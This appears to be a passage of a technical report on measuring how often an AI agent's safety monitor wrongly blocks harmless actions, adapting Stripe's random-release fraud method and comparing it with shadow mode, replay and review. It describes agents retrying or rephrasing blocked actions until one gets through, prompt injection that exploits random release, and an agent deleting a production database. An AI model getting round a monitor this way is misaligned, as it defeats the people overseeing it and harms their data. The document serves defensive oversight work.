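Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the system's precision is 80%. To calculate recall, Manapat multiplies the 4,000 by 20, because Stripe released one in every 20 payments it would otherwise have blocked. This gives about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 scored below it, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89.

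The talk doesn't give the false-positive rate, but the same figures are enough to calculate it. The 1,000 legitimate payments among those released represent about 20,000 legitimate payments that Radar would have blocked. The rate is therefore

20,000 / (890,000 + 20,000) = 2.2%

An analyst who forgot to multiply by 20 would get a false-positive rate of 1,000 / 891,000, or 0.11%, about a twentieth of the correct figure. Precision would still be correct, because every released payment has the same weight.

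According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but the article doesn't explain how Stripe measured this. The article also says that roughly 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. If that figure counts attempted fraud, a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones, and Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate ones. About half of its blocks would then be wrong if it caught every fraud, and more if it missed some.

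### Why the estimate is unbiased

In the general method, each released action counts as one divided by its release probability. An action released with a probability of 5% counts as 20, and one released with a probability of 50% counts as 2. If pᵢ is the release probability of action i, the estimated number of wrong blocks is

x = sum of 1 / pᵢ over the released actions that proved harmless

The false-positive rate is then x / (x + A), as before, where A is the number of harmless actions that the monitor allowed.

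An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the draw equals the true value. Consider one harmless action that the monitor would block, with a release probability of 5%. It adds 20 to the estimate if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so its average contribution is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0 = 1

Each harmless would-be block adds 1 to the sum on average, whatever its release probability, and harmful ones add nothing. On average, the sum therefore equals the true number of wrong blocks. The estimate of the false-positive rate is slightly biased because it is a ratio, but the bias here is far too small to matter.

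This holds even if the monitor relied on information that nobody recorded, because the draw doesn't depend on that information. Reweighting an ordinary log uses the same formula but doesn't protect against unrecorded information. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, lists three conditions for such weighting: the analyst must know or be able to estimate each case's chance of being observed, outcomes must be missing at random, and there must be overlap. A company that makes the draw itself meets the first two conditions by design, and the third if it gives every would-be block some chance of release.

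The company can make the estimate more precise by using the total number of would-be blocks, which it knows. Suppose it lets each of 1,000 would-be blocks run with an independent 5% probability, and by chance 60 run instead of the expected 50. If 48 of these are harmless, multiplying 48 by 20 gives an estimate of 960 wrong blocks. Multiplying the known total of 1,000 by the harmless share, 48 / 60, gives 800 instead, and in this example the second method's margin of error is less than half as wide. When the probability of running varies between actions, the company weights each action that ran by 1 divided by its probability. The harmless share is then the total weight of the harmless actions divided by the total weight of all the actions that ran.

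### Where the method comes from

Manapat says a paper from Microsoft and Facebook on advertising models inspired Stripe's method. The description fits *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), by Bottou, Peters and colleagues, who worked on the system that places advertisements on Bing's search pages. They wanted to know how many clicks the pages would have received under a different scoring model. For a controlled experiment, they would have had to build the new version fully and run it for a couple of months.

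They instead reused records from a system that had made some of its choices at random, and gave each record a weight:

probability of the recorded choice under the proposed system / its probability under the system that was running

If the running system made a choice with probability 0.1 and the proposed one would make it with probability 0.3, the record counts three times. Random release is a special case in which the proposed system allows everything, so the weight of each released action is 1 divided by the release probability.

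The formula divides by zero if the proposed system might make a choice that the running system would never have made. Bottou and colleagues conclude that the data must come from an experiment with active randomisation.

Once a company has such data, it can test any number of proposed systems on the same records. Manapat sees this as an advantage over an A/B test, which compares only the versions that are running. The invented company could use its released actions to correct the misleading 0.10% rate it found for its revised monitor. If it estimates from them that about 800 of the original blocks were wrong, the corrected rate is 0.90%, the true rate.

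The released actions can also provide training data for the next monitor. Stripe gave each released payment the same weight in training as in evaluation.

### The invented deployment with 5% released

Suppose the company releases 50 of its 1,000 would-be blocks in one month, chosen at random. After three months, it finds that 40 of them were harmless and 10 were harmful. It estimates that 40 / 50 of all would-be blocks, or 800, were wrong. The false-positive rate is

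800 / (800 + 98,950) = 0.80%

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| False-positive rate | 0.80% | 0.67% to 0.89% |
| Recall | 80% | 69% to 87% |

The intervals treat the releases as independent and the labels as correct.

Random release let about 10 harmful actions run that the monitor would have stopped, in addition to the 50 it missed. A month in shadow mode would have let 200 such actions run. A trial with a lenient threshold in a tenth of sessions would also have let about 10 run, but would have given a wider range for the false-positive rate, 0.54% to 1.09%. However, that trial would have kept the highest-scoring actions blocked, whereas random release can let any blocked action run.

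The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of releases and much less on the release rate. In Manapat's example, Stripe also releases 5%, but this gives it 5,000 outcomes instead of 50. Its interval for the share of wrong blocks is about a tenth as wide, and its false-positive rate is between about 2.1% and 2.3%. A company with less traffic has to release a larger share of its blocks to get the same precision.

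### How many actions to release

The company can choose the precision it wants and calculate how many releases it needs. If s is the expected share of wrong blocks and m is the margin of error, the number for a 95% interval is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

For a share of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 releases.

| Margin on the share of wrong blocks | Releases needed | Harmful actions expected to run | Resulting range for the false-positive rate |
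|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 12 | 0.70% to 0.90% |
| ±5 points | 246 | 49 | 0.75% to 0.85% |
| ±2.5 points | 984 | 197 | 0.78% to 0.83% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many releases and lets through four times as much harm. A company that has no estimate of the share of blocked actions that are harmless should assume 50%, which gives the largest sample, about 385 releases for a margin of 5 points.

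At 50 releases a month, the company would need about five months to release 246 blocked actions. It could release that many in one month by letting about a quarter of its blocked actions run, but the total expected harm would be the same. A slower schedule gives the company time to stop if something goes badly wrong. But the monitor, the agents or their work may change over five months, and the result would then be an average over different conditions.

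If the company only wants to know the rate for one month, it can release fewer blocked actions. About 198 would be enough for a margin of 5 percentage points, because they would make up a fifth of that month's blocks, leaving only the other four fifths to estimate.

### Releasing fewer of the riskiest actions

Manapat considers it wasteful to release all blocked payments at the same rate, because the outcome is much less certain for a payment that scores 51, just above the threshold, than for one that scores 100. Stripe therefore lowered the release probability as the score rose, to perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 for the highest scores. Manapat compares this to a budget in which a risk team might allow $10,000 a month of fraud from released payments and should spend most of it on doubtful cases.

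For each payment, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and allows the payment if the number is below the payment's release probability. It logs the score, the original verdict, the final action and the release probability, which is needed to calculate the weight afterwards.

Manapat gives a toy example with four payments whose outcomes Stripe saw. A legitimate payment that scored 10 and a fraudulent one that scored 45 fell below the blocking threshold of 50, and each has a weight of 1. Stripe let the other two through although they scored above 50. The legitimate one has a weight of 4, and the fraudulent one, which scored 65, has a weight of 5. At the threshold of 50, fraud accounts for 5 of the total blocked weight of 9, so precision is 56%. A threshold of 62 would block only the fraudulent payment that scored 65, which would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 5 /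 6, or 83%. Four payments are far too few for a decision, but with enough data, a company could predict the effect of a new threshold before using it.

The invented company could do the same. In the lenient-threshold trial, danger rose with the monitor's score. Here are the score bands scaled up to a full month, with three possible release schedules.

| Score band | Would-be blocks | Harmful among them | Flat schedule | Gentle slope | Steep slope |
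|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 400 | 30 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Middle | 400 | 70 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Highest | 200 | 100 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Actions released** | | | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| **Harmful actions expected to run** | | | 10 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| **Approximate margin on the false-positive rate** | | | ±0.10 points | ±0.12 points | ±0.22 points |

The gentle slope prevents more than a quarter of the harm and loses little precision. The steep slope prevents about half of the harm but roughly doubles the margin of error. Only one action from the highest band runs, so the company has to judge all 200 blocks in that band by its outcome.

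If every harmful action did equal damage, the best schedule would be nearly flat. For a given number of harmful releases, the estimate is most precise when each band's release probability is proportional to the square root of its harmless share. The lowest band's probability would then be only about 1.4 times that of the highest. A steeper slope is better if harmful actions with high scores do more damage than those with low scores. If a harmful action in the highest band did nine times as much damage, that band's best release probability would be a third as high. Manapat also notes that Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one on the slide.

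Very low release probabilities make the estimate unstable. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped dramatically because single payments with a weight of 10,000 were entering or leaving the window. In Manapat's example of a million payments, releasing one more legitimate payment with that weight would raise the estimated number of false positives from 20,000 to 30,000 and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 3.3%.

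The effect would be worse for the invented company. If it released each action in the highest band with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would release one about every four years. In months without a release, the basic formula would count no wrong blocks in that band. If a released action turned out to be harmless, the formula would add 10,000 wrong blocks to a month with only 1,000 blocks, and the estimated false-positive rate would exceed 9%. The formula is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimate balances the many small underestimates, but no single month's figure would be useful.

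Bottou and colleagues deal with this by clipping. They discard records whose weight exceeds a limit and calculate the most that the discarded records could have contributed. They got consistent results by setting the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data, though they note that the theory requires choosing the limit beforehand. If the invented company discarded the highest band, it would estimate 700 wrong blocks in the other two and allow for anything from 0 to 200 in the highest. The false-positive rate would then be between 0.70% and 0.90%, plus a margin for chance.

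Manapat suggests calculating error bars by bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the logged rows, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. But resampling can only reuse rows in the log, so if a month's log contains no high-weight release, the error bars will be misleadingly narrow.

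### One draw for repeated attempts

An agent that is blocked often tries again. If every attempt gets its own 5% draw, the chance that at least one of ten attempts runs is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A persistent agent would therefore get a dangerous action through far more often than the company intended. Claude Code's limits on repeated blocks reduce this risk but don't remove it. An agent that stops after three blocks in a row still has a 14% chance of getting at least one action through, and one that reaches the limit of 20 blocks in a session has a 64% chance.

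Retries distort the estimate as well. The company's specification counts repeats of a blocked command only once. If each attempt gets a new draw with a 5% chance of release, a command that the agent tries up to ten times has a 40% chance of being released, but the company would still give it a weight of 20. On average, that command would count as eight blocks, wrong or correct, instead of one.

Manapat describes the same problem with fraudsters who try a card ten times in a row. The method needs independent events, and ten attempts by one person aren't independent. Stripe therefore treated the whole payment session as one event and either allowed or blocked all of its payments.

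Matching an agent's attempts can be hard because they may look different. Cursor reports that its agent can often narrow a blocked action or choose another tool. Software that matched only identical commands would treat the new version as a separate action and give it a new draw. A single draw per session avoids this problem. The software can calculate the draw from the session's identifier and a secret key, so that every attempt gets the same result and neither the agent nor the user can predict it. As in the trial with two thresholds, the company should also keep a restarted task in its original group.

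If the company makes one draw per session, random release amounts to running shadow mode in 5% of sessions. As in shadow mode, agents in the drawn sessions never react to a block. This also concentrates the danger, because an agent that attempts several harmful actions in a drawn session can complete them all. The company can limit the danger by releasing only the first would-be block in each drawn session, but it would then learn what share of first blocks are wrong, which may differ from the share for all blocks.

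Drawing by session also costs precision, as it did in the trial with two thresholds. If each session contains k would-be blocks and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the required number of releases grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)r

With five would-be blocks per session and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the company would need about 738 releases instead of 246 for a margin of 5 points.

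### Actions that are never released

When Stripe releases a fraudulent payment, the loss is roughly the price of the goods. An agent's action can do much more damage, so a company would probably never release some kinds of action, such as sending customer data to outsiders. The overlap condition in *Beyond survivorship bias* fails for these actions because the company can't observe their outcomes. It can't learn about them from releases of other actions either, so it has to rely on review or report a range.

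Suppose the invented company never releases production deletions, which make up 300 of its 1,000 would-be blocks. It releases 5% of the other 700, or 35 actions, and expects two or three of these to be harmful instead of ten. If the harmless share of the sample matches the true share, the company estimates that 650 of the 700 blocks were wrong. Anywhere from 0 to 300 of the deletions could also have been wrongly blocked, so the false-positive rate is between 0.65% and 0.95%. Allowing for chance in the sample widens the range to about 0.56% to 0.98%, which is less than half as wide as the 0% to 1.0% from the log alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the deletions, and reviewers could often find out whether a deletion was harmful by replaying it.

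The company should define the excluded class in a written rule before any draw. If a manager can withdraw an action after seeing that it was drawn, the released actions are no longer a random sample.

### Checking an action before its release

As a precaution, the company can have a person review each sampled action and veto any that seem dangerous. This reduces the harm but brings back selective labels, because the company then sees outcomes only for the actions the person lets run.

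Suppose the 50 sampled actions include 10 harmful and 40 harmless ones, and the reviewer vetoes 8 of the harmful ones and 4 of the harmless ones. Of the 38 actions that run, 36 (95%) are harmless. If the company applied that share to all 1,000 blocks, it would estimate a false-positive rate of 0.95%. It should instead count the 12 vetoed actions as unknown. Between 36 and 48 of the 50 could then be harmless, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.72% and 0.96%, not counting sampling error.

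The company can avoid this gap by using the reviewer's opinion to lower an action's release probability without reducing it to zero. For example, it could run all 38 actions that the reviewer cleared and a random quarter of the 12 suspicious ones, counting each of those three suspicious actions four times. On average, one of the three is harmless and two are harmful. The company therefore counts an average of 36 harmless actions from the cleared group and 4 from the suspicious group, which gives the correct total of 40. About four harmful actions run, compared with ten if all 50 had run, but the estimate is less precise. Actions that the reviewer considers too dangerous ever to run belong in the excluded class.

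Supervision during the release can limit the damage from the actions that do run. The company could handle each one as follows.

1. Save a snapshot of the affected files and systems, and test that it can be restored.
2. Let the action run while an engineer watches.
3. Check what changed and where any data went.
4. If the action did damage, restore the snapshot.
5. Label the action by the harm it would have done without the snapshot or the engineer's help.

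*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, defines rollback as restoring an earlier state when the operation is reversible. Many of the blocked uploads can't be rolled back, because nobody can recall a file once a stranger has copied it. The engineer may also stop an action halfway because it looks dangerous. Unless the action has already caused harm, nobody then learns whether it would have, just as if a reviewer had vetoed it.

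### The case for and against releasing flagged actions

Random release means the company knowingly runs actions that its own monitor flagged as dangerous. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) discusses the ethics of similar choices in lending, hiring and medicine, and warns that random approval can hurt the people approved. A borrower who can't repay ends up with a worse credit record, and a patient may undergo unnecessary tests.

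But refusing every suspicious case also does harm. People without a credit history may be unable to get the loan they need to build one. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem. In one of their simulations, a model wrongly refused everyone in a group that made up 15% of the population. Its AUC was 0.811 on the cases it had collected, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model trained on representative data. But its AUC on the whole population was only 0.660, compared with the other model's 0.756. A monitor that always blocks a harmless kind of upload could look equally good in the company's own records.

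Chien and colleagues also consider recourse, which means telling refused people what they could change to be approved. A monitor does something similar when it gives an agent the reason for a block. The agent may then get the work done, but the company learns only about the changed action, so recourse can't replace random release for measuring mistakes.

In the invented deployment, four out of five released actions are harmless work that the monitor would have stopped by mistake, so most of the affected users benefit. The number of harmful actions that run rises from 50 to about 60 a month. These averages are a poor guide to the worst case, though, because one leaked customer database could outweigh everything the company gains from the estimate.

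It also matters who bears the loss. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the shop normally loses the money. Manapat mentions a budget for deliberately letting fraud through but doesn't say whether Stripe or the shops pay for it. A company takes the risk itself if it lets blocked actions run only in its own systems, with its managers' approval. If it sells agents to others, it would be experimenting with its customers' data, which would be much easier to justify if the customers had agreed and the company had promised to pay for any damage.

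Running blocked actions also creates a legal risk. After an accident, the company's log would show that the monitor had flagged the action and that the company ran it anyway. An injured customer could use this as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. A written protocol that sets limits, requires supervision and excludes a class of actions might help the company show that it took reasonable care, but how much it would help depends on the jurisdiction and on what the company has promised in its contracts. If the company has promised to enforce every block, it cannot release blocked actions at random without breaking the contract.

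Attackers can also exploit the random draw. Suppose a hostile web page tells every agent that reads it to leak a password, and the monitor flags each attempt. If each session has a 5% chance of being drawn to let flagged actions run, about 5 out of every 100 affected sessions would leak the password. Drawing separately for each session doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can reach many sessions. The company could exclude actions prompted by outside text from the draw, if it can identify them reliably.

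The benefit of further releases falls as the operator learns more. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, models a decision-maker who weighs the immediate harm of accepting a doubtful case against the value of learning its outcome for later decisions. For a group of similar cases, the best policy is to accept them readily at first and require a higher success rate as more outcomes are observed. An operator can apply the same reasoning by setting a target margin of error in advance and ending the releases once the estimate reaches it.

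### Published use with AI agents

No one appears to have published a trial of random release with a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents. Published false-positive rates for agents come from other methods. Pal and colleagues use labelled examples and independently judged samples, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measures how often a safeguard blocks harmless actions in simulated and test infrastructure.

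Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the closest proposal in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*. They describe a small model that predicts whether an agent's next step, such as a tool call, is worth carrying out, and a larger model that carries out only the steps that pass. Rejected steps have no outcomes to train on, so the small model can't learn which rejections were mistakes. Wang and colleagues recommend running a random sample of rejected steps at a known rate and weighting each by one divided by its probability of running.

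They also point out that randomness in the ordinary selection process may not be enough. If the system chooses at random only among steps above a threshold, steps below it still have no chance of running, so the random sample has to explicitly include rejected steps.

Unlike a safety monitor, the small model in Wang and colleagues' proposal rejects steps mainly to save computing, so running a rejected step by mistake usually wastes money instead of destroying data. They have not tested the proposal in a trial, and they leave open how high the minimum release probability must be when the agent and its work keep changing. A company that tried random release with a safety monitor would have to work out that minimum and also limit the damage from each release.

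## Combining the methods for a particular deployment

The table puts the results for the invented deployment side by side. The true false-positive rate is 0.80%.

| Method | Range for the false-positive rate | Main assumption | Harmful actions that ran because of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0% to 1.0% | None about the blocked actions | 0 |
| Log, with a limit on the danger of blocked actions | 0.64% to 0.98% | Blocked actions are at most three times as likely to be harmful as allowed ones of the same kind | 0 |
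| Blind review of 200 blocks | 0.70% to 0.91% | Reviewers err as often on blocked actions as on the calibration cases | 0 |
| Replay of all 1,000 blocks in a copy | 0.76% to 0.82% | The copy reveals harm as often for blocked actions as for allowed ones | 0 |
| Random release of 5% | 0.67% to 0.89% | The draw is random and the outcomes are independent | 10 |
| Lenient threshold in half of sessions | 0.63% to 0.98% | Both groups of sessions get similar work | 50 |
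| Shadow mode for a month | 0.75% to 0.86% | Later months resemble this one | 200 |

The methods' ranges reflect different sources of error, so their widths aren't directly comparable. Replay causes no harm and has the narrowest range, but the narrow range doesn't by itself show that replay is the best method.

### What the ranges measure

The ranges for shadow mode and random release reflect chance, so more data narrows them. After a year of unchanged conditions, the range would be about 0.79% to 0.82% for shadow mode and 0.77% to 0.83% for random release. The range from the log alone would still be 0% to 1.0%, because the company would not know what any blocked action would have done. The range for the lenient threshold reflects both chance and unknown outcomes. A year of data would narrow it to about 0.68% to 0.92%, but no amount of data would narrow it further than 0.70% to 0.90%, because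 the lenient monitor also blocks some actions.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows. In his view, identification problems are often the greater difficulty. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses the term "ignorance region" for the set of values that even an unlimited sample can't rule out.

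Review and replay can also have errors that their ranges don't reflect. Suppose the copy reveals only 40% of the harm among blocked actions, instead of the 80% the company measured, because many uploads cause harm elsewhere. The company would then estimate a rate of 0.90%, with a range that is just as narrow but excludes the true rate.

Averaging the results would therefore make little sense. The company can instead look for rates that fit every assumption it accepts. If it is confident that at most 300 of the month's actions were harmful, its log gives a range of 0.75% to 1.0%. The counts from the lenient threshold give 0.70% to 0.90%. The rate must then lie between 0.75% and 0.90%, apart from sampling error. If two such ranges didn't overlap, and chance couldn't explain the gap, at least one assumption would be false.

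### From harmful actions to expected loss

In the last column of the table, an overwritten file counts the same as a lost customer database. To account for the difference, the company can calculate the expected loss. For each action that the monitor would block, the company multiplies three numbers: the chance that the measurement lets the action run, the chance that the action is harmful, and the cost of the damage if it is. It then adds up the results.

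Suppose every harmful action costs $500 to fix. Suppose instead that one of the 200 harmful blocked actions would have deleted the customer database, at a cost of $5 million.

| Method | All harmful actions cost $500 | One costs $5 million and scores above 0.9 | One costs $5 million and scores 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | $100,000 | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Lenient threshold in half of sessions | $25,000 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
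| Random release of 5% | $5,000 | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Random release of 5%, except production deletions | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

When all harmful actions do equal damage, random release causes a fifth as much loss as the lenient threshold. If one catastrophic action scores above 0.9, random release causes ten times as much loss, because the lenient monitor still blocks that action. If the action scores only 0.7, random release again causes less loss, so the score alone is poor protection against rare disasters. Excluding production deletions protects against them whatever their score.

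The average also combines two very different outcomes. With random release, the company has a 95% chance of losing about $5,000 that month and a 5% chance of losing about $5 million. If one such action came up every month, the chance of releasing at least one within a year would be 46%. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should exclude these actions from random release, even if the average loss looks affordable.

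The harm an action does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an agent's mistake that caused a 30-hour outage at a rental-management platform. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of the hosting company Railway that the agent found a long-lived access token and used it to call an interface that deleted data immediately. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the same deletion. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion, so the same command would do much less damage today.

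Irreversible actions are rare in ordinary traffic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API as irreversible. The share among blocked actions is probably much higher, because auto mode's monitor targets irreversible actions, among others.

With the cost of harm included, the square-root rule for release probabilities makes the probability for each class of action proportional to

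√(s / d)

Here s is the harmless share of the class and d is the average damage from a harmful action in it. If harmful deletions do 10,000 times as much damage as harmful uploads and the harmless shares are similar, the company should release deletions at a hundredth of the rate for uploads, or 0.05% instead of 5%. It would then release one of its 300 monthly deletions about every seven months, too rarely to be useful. It would do better to replay deletions in a copy instead of releasing any.

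The formula requires estimates of s and d, which a company may not have at first. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study a similar problem in recommendation systems. They show that equal probabilities protect best against the worst case when the designer knows neither which system it will evaluate nor how likely each outcome is. A company with no earlier measurements could therefore start with the same rate for every action it is willing to release. They also warn that setting the probabilities directly from noisy predictions makes the final estimate less precise, and recommend pulling the predictions towards an average.

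They minimise only the error of the estimate. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) also requires the data collection to be safe. For a monitor, this could mean first setting a limit on losses and then seeking the most precise estimate within that limit.

The measurement budget should depend on how much the estimate is worth. If a wrong block costs $5 in lost time, the company can tell from the log alone that its 1,000 blocks waste at most $5,000 a month. A month in shadow mode would cost $100,000, as much as 20 months in which every block was wrong. A more expensive measurement makes sense only if wrong blocks do more harm than this, such as leading users to turn the monitor off.

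### A coding agent in a disposable environment

Suppose an agent works on a copy of a code repository, in a container that the company deletes after each task. The container holds no real passwords, and a person reviews the agent's changes before they enter the main repository. Flagged actions can do little lasting damage, so the company can use shadow mode and observe their outcomes directly.

1. Send all network traffic to a recording proxy that answers with placeholders, as Wu and colleagues suggest. An attempted upload then appears in the record, but nothing leaves the container.
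2. Run the monitor in shadow mode and save a snapshot before each flagged action.
3. Label each flagged action by what it would have done with a real network and no snapshot.
4. Stop after finding 400 harmless flagged actions, or immediately if anything escapes the container.
5. Turn on blocking, but keep a random 5% of sessions in shadow mode.

With 400 independent false positives, the margin of error is about a tenth of the rate, or 0.08 percentage points if the rate is 0.80%. Collecting that many would take about two weeks at the invented company's volume, or longer if many flags came from the same few sessions. The last step lets the company keep estimating the rate after blocking starts, at almost no risk.

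The plan depends on keeping real passwords out of the container, because reversing an action can't undo a leak. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that lets each command run and then shows the agent what changed so it can reverse any damage. On one benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval system. They attribute this to leaked credentials.

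The company shouldn't apply the resulting rate to production work, where the same monitor may block far more harmless actions.

### An agent with access to production systems

Suppose the agent can restart services, change settings and delete data that customers depend on. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even in auto mode. Letting every flagged action run would be hard to justify, so the company should begin with methods that don't run any flagged actions and stop once it knows enough to make its decision.

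Suppose it plans to rework the monitor if the false-positive rate is above 0.5%.

1. Before blocking starts, add a delay to deletions, narrow the agent's permissions, and score any logs from earlier work. Manapat advises planning the evaluation before a model first goes into production, because the missing outcomes are hard to recover later.
2. Once the monitor is blocking, calculate the range from the log. If the monitor blocked only 0.4% of actions, the company could stop here, because its false-positive rate would almost certainly be below 0.5%. With a range of 0% to 1.0%, it has to continue.
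3. Review 200 blocks blind. The resulting range of 0.70% to 0.91% lies entirely above 0.5%, so the company can stop and start improving the monitor if it trusts its reviewers.
4. If it doesn't, release 5% of the blocked uploads and routine commands, and replay the 300 blocked deletions in a copy.

About 35 actions run in the last step, and two or three of them are harmful. If the copy has the same error rates as before, the replays add about 150 harmless deletions to the 650 wrong blocks estimated from the releases. The false-positive rate is then 0.80%, with a 95% interval of about 0.71% to 0.84%. The 95% interval from the releases alone is 0.56% to 0.98%.

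The copy's error rates are the least reliable part of the estimate. The monitor allowed no production deletions, so the company has no real deletions with known outcomes to test the copy on. Its engineers would have to stage some, including some whose harm isn't obvious.

Reviewers can also label the 35 actions before they run. The outcomes would then show whether the reviewers pass harmless actions as often as the company assumed. Two or three harmful actions are too few to check how often the reviewers pass harmful ones.

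The company should stop releasing actions when the whole range lies on one side of 0.5%, when it has spent its loss budget, or when a released action does damage that takes more than an hour to repair. In the last case, the sample always ends with a harmful action, so the estimated false-positive rate will tend to be slightly low.

### An agent whose irreversible actions affect outsiders

Other agents email customers, pay invoices or post in public. A snapshot is little help with these actions because, as *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes, restoring files can't "un-send" a web request. The company can reverse some outside actions with a second request, such as one that shuts down a server the agent has rented, but it can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

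The company should therefore rule out live shadow mode, a lenient threshold and random release for these actions. The people who could be harmed haven't agreed to the experiment, and a single bad message could do more harm than the measurement is worth.

It should also consider the policy definition of a wrong block, because the harm from an unsent email often has no definite answer.

Before launch, the company can have employees play the customers and run the monitor in shadow mode on these rehearsals. The rehearsals provide calibration cases in which the agent, not a test writer, chose the action. Reviewers then label these cases under the policy. After launch, the company holds each blocked message, calculates the range from the log, and has two people blindly review 200 randomly chosen blocks. It can send the messages that they clear, which recovers some of the lost work, but those messages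 aren't a random sample.

Reviewing all 1,000 blocks instead of 200 would narrow the estimate only a little. Doubling the 200 calibration cases as well would reduce the margin of error on the share of wrong blocks to about 6 percentage points. After a few hundred reviews, the company should therefore work on better calibration cases. It can stop when every value in the range would lead to the same decision, or when the remaining doubt is whether the calibration cases resemble real blocks, since adding more of the same cases can't resolve that.

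### When to measure again

A measured false-positive rate applies to one monitor, one agent and one mix of work. All three can change quickly. According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October and January.

| What changed | What the company can reuse | What it should do |
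|---|---|---|
| The monitor's threshold | Stored scores and labelled actions | Recalculate the rate, and label more actions if few lie near the new threshold |
| The monitor's model or instructions | Labelled actions, which the new version can score | Review a new sample of blocks and measure the reviewers' error rates on it |
| The agent | The definitions and procedures | Measure again, because the agent may choose different actions |
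| The mix of work | The rate for each kind of action | Recalculate the overall rate for the new mix, and sample any new kind of action |

A change in the mix can greatly affect the false-positive rate. If uploads to unlisted sites doubled in the invented deployment and nothing else changed, the rate would rise from 0.80% to 1.24%.

Lowering one error rate can change the other. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode in tests, Anthropic gave the monitor more information about its environment. The miss rate across the tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a false-positive rate for the revised monitor, so readers can't assume the earlier 0.4% still applies.

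Users' rules can also change which actions reach the monitor. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In auto mode, actions that match the narrower rules still bypass the monitor. If those actions are mostly harmless, the false-positive rate rises even though the monitor wrongly blocks no more actions than before.

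Between measurements of the false-positive rate, a company can watch for signs that it should measure the rate again. According to Trębacz and colleagues, for example, OpenAI tracks how often Codex requests review, how often the monitor approves or rejects, the added delay, user overrides, and frequently flagged commands. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these signals alone.

The invented company averages 250 blocks a week and should investigate any week with an unusually high or low count. It should set the limits from the variation in past weeks, because real blocks cluster. If blocks were independent, chance alone would rarely take the count below 200 or above 300.

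The false-positive rate can rise even if the block rate stays steady. If the monitor blocked 100 more harmless actions a month and 100 fewer harmful ones, total blocks would still be 1,000, but the false-positive rate would rise to 0.90%.

A sudden increase in overrides for one rule or command can reveal such a change. The overall level of overrides is harder to interpret, partly because users' habits change with experience. In Claude Code, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company should therefore compare overrides among users with similar experience.

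An increase in sessions with repeated denials could mean that the monitor has started blocking a harmless routine step, or that an agent keeps attempting something harmful. Reviewers can usually tell which by reading a few dozen of the blocked actions. A full measurement is worthwhile if the cause isn't a single fault that the company can fix. The company should also repeat the blind review every few months, because a slow change may not trigger any alarm.

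### What a published false-positive rate should state

Published false-positive rates for auto mode include 0.4% from Anthropic, 31.9% from Ji and colleagues, and 3.9% from Wu and colleagues on their safe twins. The 3.9% is the share of tasks in which the monitor blocked the necessary command at least once, and Wu and colleagues ran the monitor on an OpenAI model.

A reader can interpret such a figure only if its publisher states the following.

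- What makes a block wrong, and who or what applied that test.
- The number of wrong blocks and the number of harmless actions, and whether these are counts of actions, tasks or sessions.
- Whether the total includes actions that fixed rules allowed, and how it treats timeouts and refusals.
- Where the actions came from, when, and how the publisher selected them.
- The versions of the monitor, its underlying model, the policy and the agent.
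- How the publisher estimated the outcomes of actions that never ran, and the measured error rates of any reviewers or copies it used.
- The margin of error due to chance, and separately the range due to outcomes that nobody saw.
- The share of harmful actions that the same version missed, since a monitor that blocks nothing has no false positives.
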